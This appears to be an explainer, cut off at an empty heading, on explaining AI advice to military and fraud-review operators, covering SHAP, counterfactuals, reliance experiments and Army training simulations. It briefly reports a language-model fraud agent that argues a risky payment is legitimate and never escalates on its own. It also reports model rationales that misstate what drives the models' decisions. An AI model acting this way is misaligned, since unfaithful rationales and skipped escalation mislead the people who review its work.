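# Explainable AI for Military and Financial Risk Operators

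## Risk operators, AI advice and explanations

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of computer science that tries to show why an AI system produced a particular output. It exists because many accurate models are too large for a person to follow. A fraud model, for example, may weigh thousands of inputs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the organised field to a 2016 programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, which funded methods that explain a finished model from the outside.

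Some of the people who now see such explanations are risk operators, who monitor AI alerts or recommendations and decide whether to accept them, reject them or escalate them to a more senior reviewer. The system's advice is its output, such as a risk score, a verdict or a plan. An explanation is further information about why the system produced that advice. Either can easily be right when the other is wrong. For example, a fraud alert can be correct but come with a misleading explanation, or it can be a false alarm with an accurate account of how the model reached it.

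### Two operators at work

Military risk operators make their fastest decisions when identifying aircraft. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed aircraft pictures to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each plane was friendly or hostile, based on the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the tail. In most rounds, an algorithm or a human analyst then gave its own answer, and the cadets could keep or change theirs. They could not refer the decision to anyone else. These time limits are realistic for air defence. When a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to the advocacy group ARI.

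Other military work allows more time per case but involves far more cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Maven Smart System, a US targeting system, let 20 people do work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. This also means that only a hundredth as many people might notice a bad recommendation.

The financial example is payment fraud at a large online merchant, described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). A model scores every transaction from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments scoring under 500 and declines those above 617, and human analysts review most of the rest. The analyst checks the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the buyer's device and location, and the card's history, then approves, declines or escalates. The merchant loses the goods and pays a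 surcharge if the analyst approves a fraudulent payment, and may lose the sale and the customer if the analyst declines an honest one. Escalation is slow and expensive because a senior analyst, though more likely to get the case right, may have to contact the buyer first.

This analyst handles the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, so its advice is less reliable there than its overall accuracy suggests. As *FAA Framework* (2025) notes, card-fraud teams usually feed investigation results back into the detection system as new rules or training data, so an operator's mistake can reappear in the next version of the model. The same paper warns that the growing number of cases can quickly exhaust the staff.

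### Kinds of explanation

Operators ask different questions about an alert, and types of explanation differ mainly in which of those questions they answer. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) built an interface for drone cyberattack alerts around a list of such questions.

An operator who asks why an alert fired needs a feature attribution, which lists the inputs that raised or lowered the model's score and by how much. A typical line is "New delivery address, +0.30". SHAP, the method Nguyen and colleagues chose, produces these attributions. They also added plots of how the risk generally changes with one input, which help with understanding the model but do not explain any single alert.

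A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in a case for the model to judge it differently. In the standard illustration, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have made the loan if the applicant earned £45,000. Formally, the model returned score p because certain variables had particular values; if those values had been different and everything else constant, it would have returned p′. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but Wachter and colleagues think that several different ones will often be more useful, since the smallest change may be impossible to make.

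A counterfactual explanation written for an applicant can point to something the applicant might be able to change, such as earning more. An operator has no personal interest in changing the verdict, but can learn which fact it depends on, and so which fact to check before acting. Nguyen and colleagues treat counterfactuals as diagnostic evidence because many of their inputs are details of network traffic that an operator can observe but not change.

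A what-if tool lets the operator change an input and see how the score changes. The best-known example, which Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe in *The What-If Tool*, lets people test a model in hypothetical situations with very little coding. Its intended users were practitioners who probe and compare models, who have more time than an analyst working through a queue. A what-if tool also requires the user to think of the right question.

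Military human-factors research has its own tradition, which developed more around automated planners than around classifiers. Researchers in this tradition use "transparency" to mean how much of an automated adviser's goals, reasoning and predictions the display shows, and one influential model sorts displays into three levels of transparency. For example, a planner that recommends one drone over another might show its goal, the constraint that rules out the alternative and the predicted arrival time.

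The newest kind of explanation is a written rationale from a language model. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a case in which the rationale conflicted with the other evidence. A fraud classifier gave a transaction a fraud probability of 0.677, and the two largest SHAP attributions both pointed towards fraud. A language-model agent reviewed the case and called the score the strongest evidence available, yet concluded that the payment was legitimate because the most similar honest transaction on file was closer (a distance of 0.014) than the most similar fraudulent one (0.072). A fixed rule sent the case to a person because the agent had disagreed with a score above 0.65. The agent could have escalated the case itself, but it did not do so in any of 60 investigations. The human reviewer therefore receives a fluent argument that the payment is legitimate, along with a score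 and a list of inputs that suggest fraud.

How far should the reviewer believe such a paragraph? The technical term is faithfulness: the degree to which an explanation represents what the model actually computes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested it by prediction. They took 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Five other models had to guess how the first would answer the second case of a pair, once without its explanation of the first case and once with it. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

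(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The measured figures ranged from 11% to 37%, so the rationales were informative. But between 5% and 15% of the rationales led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car continue straight by citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes.

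*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming edits that would actually change their own decisions, but that one style of prompting produced edits that looked more like human reasoning and were less faithful. An operator cannot tell from reading these edits that they are less faithful.

### A SHAP calculation with two inputs

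SHAP uses the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is the rise in the score. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from a base value, the model's average output when no inputs are known. They add the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the score, and average each input's effect over every possible order.

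Suppose a payment model uses two inputs, whether the delivery address is new for the customer and whether the device is new for the customer. The risk is 0.10 if neither is new, 0.30 if only the address is new, 0.20 if only the device is new and 0.60 if both are new.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
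| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A therefore receives 0.30 and B receives 0.20, which add up to the 0.50 rise from 0.10 to 0.60. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They add two other properties. An absent input gets no share, and an input's share cannot fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that, among methods that explain a score by adding up contributions, only Shapley's division satisfies all three.

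The guarantee requires a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with each new input. Twenty inputs already give more than a million, so software usually estimates the values. Common shortcuts assume that the inputs vary independently, but new addresses and new devices probably don't.

Even when the SHAP values are exact, the list on the screen doesn't show that the new address and new device raise the score more together than they do separately. On its own, the address adds 0.20 and the device adds 0.10. When both are present, the score rises by another 0.20, which SHAP splits equally between them. An analyst who reads "A: +0.30" might expect the score to drop by 0.30 without the address, but it would drop by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20.

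More important for an operator, the SHAP calculation does not take into account whether the payment was fraudulent. If the address counts as new only because the merchant lost the customer's old records, the shares are still 0.30 and 0.20 and still sum to 0.50. SHAP explains the model's output without showing that it is correct. Afroogh and colleagues describe this more generally as understanding "how a model works, not how the world works". Counterfactuals have the same limit. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The believer would withdraw that trust on learning that the person had a different birthday, but this does not show that Capricorns are trustworthy.

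### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Since advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Both are needed to describe an operator, because someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time will have 90% accuracy and a perfect hit rate but a correct rejection rate of zero. Neither rate covers escalated cases, where the operator passes the judgement to someone else, so each study has to decide how to score them.

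Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other available evidence, is usually blamed for over-reliance. It produces errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing something because no alert appeared). Most experiments, including the one at West Point, can detect only errors of commission. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

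In the easier rounds of one experiment, where the picture showed enough for a person to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and rejected right advice in 44.4%. The figures were 9.0% and 45.1% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022. Neither group saw an explanation.

The 44.4% rate for under-reliance looks too high and the 3.9% rate for over-reliance too low, so the figures probably exaggerate how much bigger a problem under-reliance is. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. They describe looking for advice that contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice combined (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% of them with an algorithm). The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right from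 the start and received advice that agreed with them, so they had nothing to switch. The 3.9% is too low because the total includes trials in which the advice was right and over-reliance was impossible. For trials with wrong advice alone, their statistical model puts the rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets still do better than the public, which is the paper's main finding.

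To measure reliance on AI advice, researchers need to record what people think before they see the advice and set aside the cases where they already agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred from agreement that existed beforehand. Recording initial answers also allows two narrower measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when they start out wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong.

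*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports the largest military experiment, which tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract posted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially where many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limits. It is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine recommends, but weaker evidence that explanations improve judgement, because a greater willingness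 to approve AI recommendations is an improvement only where the recommendations are sound.

### Why trust ratings do not measure reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they trust a system. Reliance is what people do with the system's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and conclude that trust is a poor guide to reliance. A trust rating covers the whole system, while good reliance means telling right advice from wrong in each case. A person may distrust a system but accept its verdict because they have only seven seconds to decide, while another may trust it strongly and still check every alert.

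The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how widely reliance can differ between two designs that users trust almost equally. The 57 participants, who all had some background in AI or machine learning, saw the system's verdict alone, with a dashboard of explanations, or with a chat assistant that explained it. Average trust was 4.20 with the dashboard and 4.23 with the assistant, but relative self-reliance was 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the assistant.

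Operators' confidence is a poor measure of how well they decide. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that professional fraud analysts felt surer of their decisions when they were shown explanations, but decided no better. The rate at which operators agree with the AI is also a poor measure, because an operator who accepts all its advice agrees 100% of the time, even when the AI is wrong.

### Testing an explanation

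Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations into three levels, and researchers still use the scheme.

Functionally grounded evaluation is a computational check that involves no people. Nguyen and colleagues ran one on their SHAP values. They took the inputs that SHAP ranked highest for an alert, replaced them with values drawn at random from the training data, and measured how far the model's probability fell. A large fall means that SHAP had identified inputs that drove the score. The check is easy to run and repeat, but it cannot show whether SHAP's ranking is useful to a person.

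In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output from a case and its explanation. Lay people can do this, so samples can be large. The weakness is that predicting a model's output isn't part of a fraud analyst's job. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at such predictions did not carry over to a real decision task. The West Point study with aircraft pictures also belongs at this level, even though its participants were future officers.

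Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real task. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that it must also use real data and a measure of success that the organisation cares about. Experts are scarce and expensive, so such tests are rare and small, and readers often have to choose between large studies with lay people and small ones with experts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, with about 309 participants on average. The application-grounded studies that Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss had three fraud analysts or five anaesthetists.

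A test of an explanation has to separate its effect from that of the advice it accompanies. This takes three experimental conditions, in which operators see the data alone, the data with the advice, or the data with both the advice and the explanation. For example, analysts might decide correctly 70% of the time with data alone, 80% with a risk score added, and 77% with both the score and an explanation. A study that compared only the first and last conditions would correctly report that an explainable AI system improved decisions by seven percentage points, but it would not show that the score had added ten points and the explanation had taken away three.

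Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthetists to judge from records of past operations when a patient was at risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the blood. The doctors did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than on their own knowledge. But the study had no arm with the model's score alone, so, as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the result doesn't show that the explanations helped. Leaving out the arm in which operators see only the data causes a different problem. If the advice makes their decisions worse, an explanation that undoes part of the harm will look like a benefit, even though the operators would have done better with neither.

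Amarasinghe and colleagues went further and added a placebo condition. In some cases, they showed analysts explanations that listed inputs picked at random, or meaningless ones such as the last two digits of an internet address. If a real explanation does no better than these, any effect it has comes from having an extra box on the screen, which may slow people down or make them think twice whatever it contains.

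## Army training software that explained its soldiers' behaviour

By 2003, more than a decade before DARPA's programme, the US Army was teaching with Full Spectrum Command, a computer game whose simulated soldiers could answer questions about what they were doing. The game, which the University of Southern California built with the commercial studio Quicksilver Software, trained captains to lead a light infantry company. Its question-and-answer feature was already called "Explainable AI" when van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) described it in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*.

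The AI controlled the soldiers who carried out the player's orders, as well as the enemy and any civilians. It gave no advice, so the player was not a risk operator in the usual sense. As such software grew more complex, it became harder to see how an order affected what the soldiers did. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players would decide their orders made no difference, or would blame the AI for their own failures, which would keep them from learning from a loss.

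Players could question the soldiers only during the after-action review, the Army's structured discussion of what happened in an exercise, why it happened, and how to do better. So they had time to read the answers, unlike an operator who has to act on a live recommendation.

### Debrief and the artificial fighter pilot

The idea of questioning software after a mission was about ten years old by then. In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) described Debrief, an addition to a simulated fighter pilot. Human pilots customarily justify their main decisions in a debriefing after each mission. Debrief let a user question the simulated pilot in a similar way, by picking a statement from its summary of the mission and asking about it.

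When a user asks why the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief retrieves the pilot's stored state from that moment, which lists attributes such as whether the other aircraft is hostile. It runs the pilot's own decision procedure on a copy of that state, isolated from the simulator, and checks that the result is still to use weapons. Then it deletes one attribute and runs the procedure again. If the pilot does something else, the attribute mattered. When an important attribute contains several facts, as the enemy aircraft does, Debrief repeats the test on each of them.

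Debrief ran seven of these simulations to explain the weapons decision, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it did. It found that the decision depended on several facts, including that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the pilot had chosen an intercept path, and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might otherwise have flown closer. The user could then ask why the rules allowed an attack, and learn that the pilot had identified the aircraft electronically and that a radar plane had confirmed the identification.

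This is a counterfactual explanation, produced 23 years before Wachter and colleagues' paper on loans. It is also arguably faithful, since Debrief reruns the procedure that made the decision instead of composing a story about it. Johnson notes that the method can miss a decision the pilot made because something was absent, unless the programmers recorded the absence explicitly. Deleting one fact at a time also fails when either of two facts would have been enough. If electronic identification and the radar plane's report had each been enough alone, deleting either one would have changed nothing, so the explanation would have included neither.

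US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief during its development. Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance and building confidence in it. The pilots also repeatedly wanted to question claims in the explanations, so he added a way to ask about beliefs as well as actions. He gives no figures, and an explanation can raise confidence in an agent whether or not the agent performs well.

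### From an order to an answer

A player of Full Spectrum Command commands about 120 soldiers in three to five platoons. Before the mission, the player fills in a grid with one task for each platoon (row) in each phase (column). During the mission, the player sees the fighting only from the company commander's viewpoint, which may be some distance away, and can change the plan by radio.

If the player orders 2nd Platoon to clear a building, the software splits the order into two tasks, assigning one squad to secure the perimeter and the others to assault the building. It divides the assault into floors, to be cleared one at a time, and assigns a squad to each. It then divides each floor into rooms, which it assigns to teams of four, and each room into movement orders for individual soldiers. When a team finishes a room, it can take another on the same floor. Meanwhile, a faster program handles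 reflexes such as taking cover and returning fire.

The game writes a record whenever someone fires a weapon and whenever a unit or task is created or changed. Each new task's record identifies the task it came from, so the software can trace a room-clearing task back to the player's order. A mission lasts 30 minutes to two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records.

For the review, a set of rules searches the log for nine kinds of key event. Six are casualties: a death or a wounding among friendly soldiers, enemies or civilians. The others are a friendly unit's first contact with the enemy, the start of a platoon's task and its completion. They appear as coloured marks on a timeline under a replay of the mission, where a cluster of marks often means a moment worth watching. The player can now move the camera anywhere, pause, click on a friendly soldier and choose from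 five questions about that soldier's platoon. The sample answers that van Lent and colleagues give come to this:

| Question | Answer for 2nd Platoon |
|---|---|
| What is the platoon's mission? | To clear a building, by securing the perimeter and assaulting the building |
| What is its mission status? | 1st Squad is securing the perimeter; 2nd Squad is waiting to assault |
| How is the platoon organised for the task? | Three squads, of 9, 9 and 7 soldiers |
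| How many soldiers are in the platoon? | 25, including 2 dead and 1 wounded |
| What is its ammunition status? | None left for heavy weapons; more than 75% used for light weapons |

The software produces these answers by filling in the blanks in ready-made sentences. Players choose their questions from a fixed menu, so every question they can ask has an answer, but they cannot ask about anything else.

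The second answer is probably the most useful. A player who sees 2nd Squad standing idle outside the building might think the AI has frozen. The status report shows that the squad's assault is a later step in the task the player assigned. The last three answers list information more than they explain behaviour.

The software's answers come from the program's own records, so they can't include invented motives, as a language model's can. But a literal reading of the log can still mislead. Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues (2005), who built the next system at the same institute, print two thousandths of a second of the game's log in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*. In that time, the program created a task and updated it four times. It was only filling in the task's details, but a word-for-word account would have described a soldier who kept changing plans.

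### Removed answers and missing reasons

Early versions of the game also answered questions about squads and four-man teams. The developers removed those answers, partly because a company commander should think about platoons, and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The AI generally followed doctrine, but it deviated in places because experts had disagreed about how to interpret the doctrine and the schedule had been tight. Nobody could see these deviations just by watching the soldiers, without their explanations.

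Removing the squad-level answers was defensible in a classroom, since a captain might have mistaken a faulty drill for the official one. But the simulated soldiers behaved the same way after the answers were removed. The Naval Reserve pilots had valued Debrief because it let them check whether the simulated pilot reasoned properly, and the squad-level answers had just been shown to allow the same kind of check. An explanation that exposes a flaw should be the last one removed from a risk operator's system, because the operator needs to know when the AI is wrong.

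The other, deeper problem was that the game could not show a player why the perimeter had to be secure before the assault. Its soldiers followed a stored order of steps, but the game held no record of the reason for that order. Trainees most need to know the reason, because a commander who understands the purpose of a step can judge when circumstances call for something different.

van Lent and colleagues considered writing a reason into every task by hand, which would add work each time someone created or changed one. They preferred to store the basic principles of infantry tactics and have an automated planner work out the soldiers' behaviour from them. The software could then answer a "why" question by retracing the planner's steps, and the explanation would be sure to match the behaviour because both would come from the same process.

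That did not happen in the successor. Gomboc and colleagues connected their system to Full Spectrum Command and to a second military simulator, OneSAF, and list the questions it could answer, none of which is a "why" question. For example, a OneSAF team suppresses enemy fire by throwing a grenade into a room before entering, but the simulator stored the throw only as a step in a procedure. The system therefore could not explain the throw or suggest another way to suppress the fire. The log also lacked some information, such as which role each soldier had in clearing a room, so the researchers had to watch the simulation run and enter the roles themselves. They recommend that simulators store goals, preconditions and effects explicitly from the start.

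A language model could now write a convincing reason for securing the perimeter first, and it might well be the correct one. That would be useful for teaching, but it would not explain the soldiers' behaviour, because the program that moved them contained no reason for it.

### The 2003 evaluation

The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003 with officers on the Infantry Captains Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia. According to van Lent and colleagues, 88% rated the game's fidelity "excellent" or "adequate", 60% thought it had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. The officers ranked the behaviour of their own simulated troops as the most important area of fidelity. The results did not explicitly mention the game's explanations and do not show whether they worked. Van Lent and colleagues planned to evaluate the explanations separately.

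The institute tried to measure learning as well as opinion. *Training Effectiveness Evaluation of the Full Spectrum Command Game* (Christ and Beal, 2004) reports that half of the 54 officers played the game alongside their normal coursework, while the other half did only the coursework. Each officer then commanded a company in a different simulation, Janus, and assessors scored how well the officer adapted decisions to events. Faults in the experimental procedure confounded the comparison between the groups, so it can't show whether the game taught anything. The remaining evidence is mostly the questionnaire, which only the players filled in. If all 27 answered, 60% is about 16 people.

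Even a clean comparison would have left the value of the explanations unknown, because no group played with the question menu switched off.

### Which explanations instructors and novices prefer

To supply the missing explanations of why characters acted, Dutch researchers built simulated characters around explicit goals and beliefs. A simulated firefighter, for example, might use foam to put out a fire because it believes there is no water. Both the goal and the belief help produce the action, so the software can offer either as the explanation. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, brings together three small studies from 2009 and 2010 that asked people which kind of explanation they preferred.

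The first study used eight Royal Netherlands Navy instructors, all experts in training the officer who takes command when a ship catches fire. Each played a 20-minute scenario and then explained twelve of the characters' actions in the way they thought would most help a trainee. Their 88 explanations were brief, with 62 containing a single belief or goal and the other 26 containing two. When they chose among computer-generated explanations, they mostly picked goals. In the second study, 20 people who knew nothing about the job did a similar exercise on fighting a house fire and tended to choose beliefs. For actions that depended on a condition, 97% of their choices were beliefs.

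Harbers and colleagues suggest that experts may not realise how easily a beginner can guess the goal. If so, instructors who design explanations will tend to leave out what trainees can't work out for themselves. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the two groups judged different actions. They nearly agreed on steps that had to follow a fixed order, which both studies included. Instructors chose beliefs 28% of the time for these steps, and novices 34%. The large gap (17% for instructors, 50% for novices) was in tasks whose parts could come in any order, and the instructors judged only three actions of that kind.

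In the third study, 30 people who could make pancakes explained a simulated cook's actions and rated the cook's own explanations from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 1.8 to 3.4. Harbers and colleagues describe the best score for each kind of action as above an average of 2.5, but the midpoint of the scale is 3, so the ratings were lukewarm.

The three studies recorded which explanations people thought would help. People can be wrong about that, and none of the studies measured learning. Harbers and colleagues add that, as far as they knew, nobody had empirically evaluated the explanations in Debrief, Full Spectrum Command or its successor.

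### Putting the AI under review

In *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) at Oregon State University introduced After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), in which a person reviews the AI's performance instead of the trainee's. The method adapts the after-action review, which the Army devised in the 1970s. A meta-analysis of 61 studies found that such reviews had a moderate benefit overall, so there was reason to expect the adaptation to help.

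In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) set out a seven-step review. A facilitator explains the rules of the review and then the AI's objective. For each stretch of play, the reviewer predicts what should happen, watches, describes what did happen and tries to explain why. The reviewer then sees the AI's own explanation and decides what to change and whether to trust the AI with such decisions. The last step is to draw lessons from the whole session.

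In the first study, 11 students used the method to assess an AI playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. All but one found it helpful, and several said it kept their thinking organised. The researchers graded the students' remarks on a standard educational scale and found that every student reached the level of evaluating the AI at least once. This is a kind of learning about the AI rather than about tactics, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the method caused that learning.

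The controlled experiment came a year later, in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI, and assigned them to groups by coin toss. Everyone watched the same AI lose the same game and saw the same explanatory diagrams, which showed the moves the AI had considered, what it expected to follow and its chances of winning. The diagrams contained ten errors in the AI's reasoning. In one, the AI predicted that two units of a certain type would appear in a round, although it had only one building to make them and a building can make only one per round. The AI made these kinds of errors naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some that were hard to notice.

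The 33 people in the AAR/AI group had to say what the AI had done, why, and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The other 32 described what the AI had done and then searched however they liked.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten errors found) | 0.233 | 0.080 |
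| Precision (share of reports that were real errors) | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The same explanation helped people much more when they had a procedure for reading it. Khanna and colleagues report that the procedure made people almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities. Average recall was about three times as high with the procedure. The difference in precision was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The group with the procedure still missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and more than four-fifths of what it reported was not on the researchers' list.

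Every group in the experiment had the diagram, so the results show the effect of adding the procedure to an explanation, not the effect of adding an explanation to the AI's play. They also don't separate the effect of the extra questions from that of the rule about finishing each row. These limits may not matter much for a training course, since an instructor can adopt the whole procedure. Full Spectrum Command's reviews also had an instructor, but trainees using its menu had to decide which soldier to ask, when, and about what.

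More recent work has shifted from how people judge an AI to how they work with one. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes an "After-Action Explanation" for teams of people and AI agents. It argues that human teammates train together until each knows how the others think, and that a person needs a similar process with an AI. Explanations often lack an interface to help a person build an overall understanding of the agent.

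### Simulated crew members for the P-8A

The US Navy has looked at simulated teammates for training on the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. The aircraft's tactical coordinator directs the crew by voice. When a trainee coordinator practises without a full crew, an instructor has to play the missing members, run the simulator and assess the trainee at the same time. Software could take over the missing roles, but the instructor would then have to keep track of it. In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) tested how much simulated teammates should report about themselves.

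The researchers recruited 45 participants, aged 18 to 63, through social media, email and word of mouth. The participants played a game in which they directed drones by voice to catch particular fish. P-8A instructors had called the game a reasonable approximation of the real task. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three levels of transparency. If a drone could not drop its line, it reported "Error" at the lowest level and "Error, Deployment" at the middle one. At the highest level, it also gave the cause, such as having run out of spotted bait.

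More transparency did not significantly improve fishing accuracy or situation awareness (the player's grasp of what was going on). But players at the highest transparency level reported a significantly higher workload than those at the lowest, particularly in mental effort and time pressure. Bond and colleagues think the cause was the steady stream of long spoken messages, since players had to wait for a gap before they could give an order. A written explanation that players could open when needed might not add the same workload.

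With about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and some results hint at one. Players at the highest level caught no wrong fish, and those at the lowest used more bait and hooks. But these comparisons appear to rest on a few averages per round, so they are weak evidence.

The choice of voice commands made a clearer difference. Players who wrote their own scored 0.57 for fishing accuracy, against 0.39 for those who had to memorise a standard set. Bond and colleagues suggest that writing the commands made people think about how the drones worked, but they did not test whether this improved learning. They also dropped six people from the group that wrote its own commands because of technical problems, and did not measure what a trainee learns from an instructor who works with such agents. They recommend repeating the experiment with P-8A crews and, if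 the Navy goes ahead before then, keeping transparency low or letting each user choose the level.

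## Choosing between uncrewed vehicles: explained recommendations

The drones in Bond and colleagues' game reported their own faults, but the player decided what to do with them. Other military software recommends a plan, which the operator accepts or rejects. Researchers have often tested this by having an operator pick an uncrewed vehicle for a mission. The software compares the options and names the best one, and the researchers vary how much of the comparison the operator sees.

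### Goals, reasoning and predictions

Many of these displays follow a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, built it on an older theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, work out what it means and predict what will happen next. Their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model (SAT) sorts what an operator can learn about an automated adviser in a similar way. Suppose the adviser recommends a drone over a boat:

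| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The adviser's current state, goals and proposed action | Send the drone to search the bay |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The drone is faster, and the boat would have to go round a headland |
| 3 | Predicted results, the chance of success and any uncertainty | The drone should arrive in 20 minutes, but wind could delay it |

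Chen and colleagues wanted a display that would help operators accept more of the right advice (the hit rate) and reject more of the wrong advice (the correct rejection rate). They did not expect trust to rise, because someone who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. They expected extra information to add work, though a display could offset some of that by doing calculations for the operator.

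A display can show a higher level without all the lower ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and the predicted result, without the reasoning. Experiments have mostly ignored this possibility. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, all of which compared less transparency with more by adding information to what was already shown. When such a display helps, it is hard to tell which information was responsible.

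### An early test with three displays

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to act as an operator managing several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, the software offered a top recommendation and a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the top recommendation was wrong in three of each set of eight.

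The most basic display named the plans without giving reasons. The next added the software's reasoning, as text and as a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also marked what the software was unsure about, using faded wedges and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives the accuracy for the two fuller displays and the rises from the basic one, which together imply these figures:

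| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Across all eight missions, participants chose correctly about 68% of the time with the basic display, 80% when it included reasoning, and 86% when it also showed uncertainty. A participant who accepted every top recommendation would have been correct 62.5% of the time. The fuller displays did not slow people down or increase their workload, and trust and perceived usability rose.

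Both rates improved, which is about as good a result as a designer could hope for. But each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so the rise from 67% to 81% means each person caught, on average, less than half an extra error. The task also suited the explanations. The software's recommendations were wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, and its explanations were always accurate. A participant who had read the commander's messages could compare them with the explanation of what the software had considered. Checking is harder when the explanation contains the same mistake as the recommendation.

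### The Recommender and its visible mistakes

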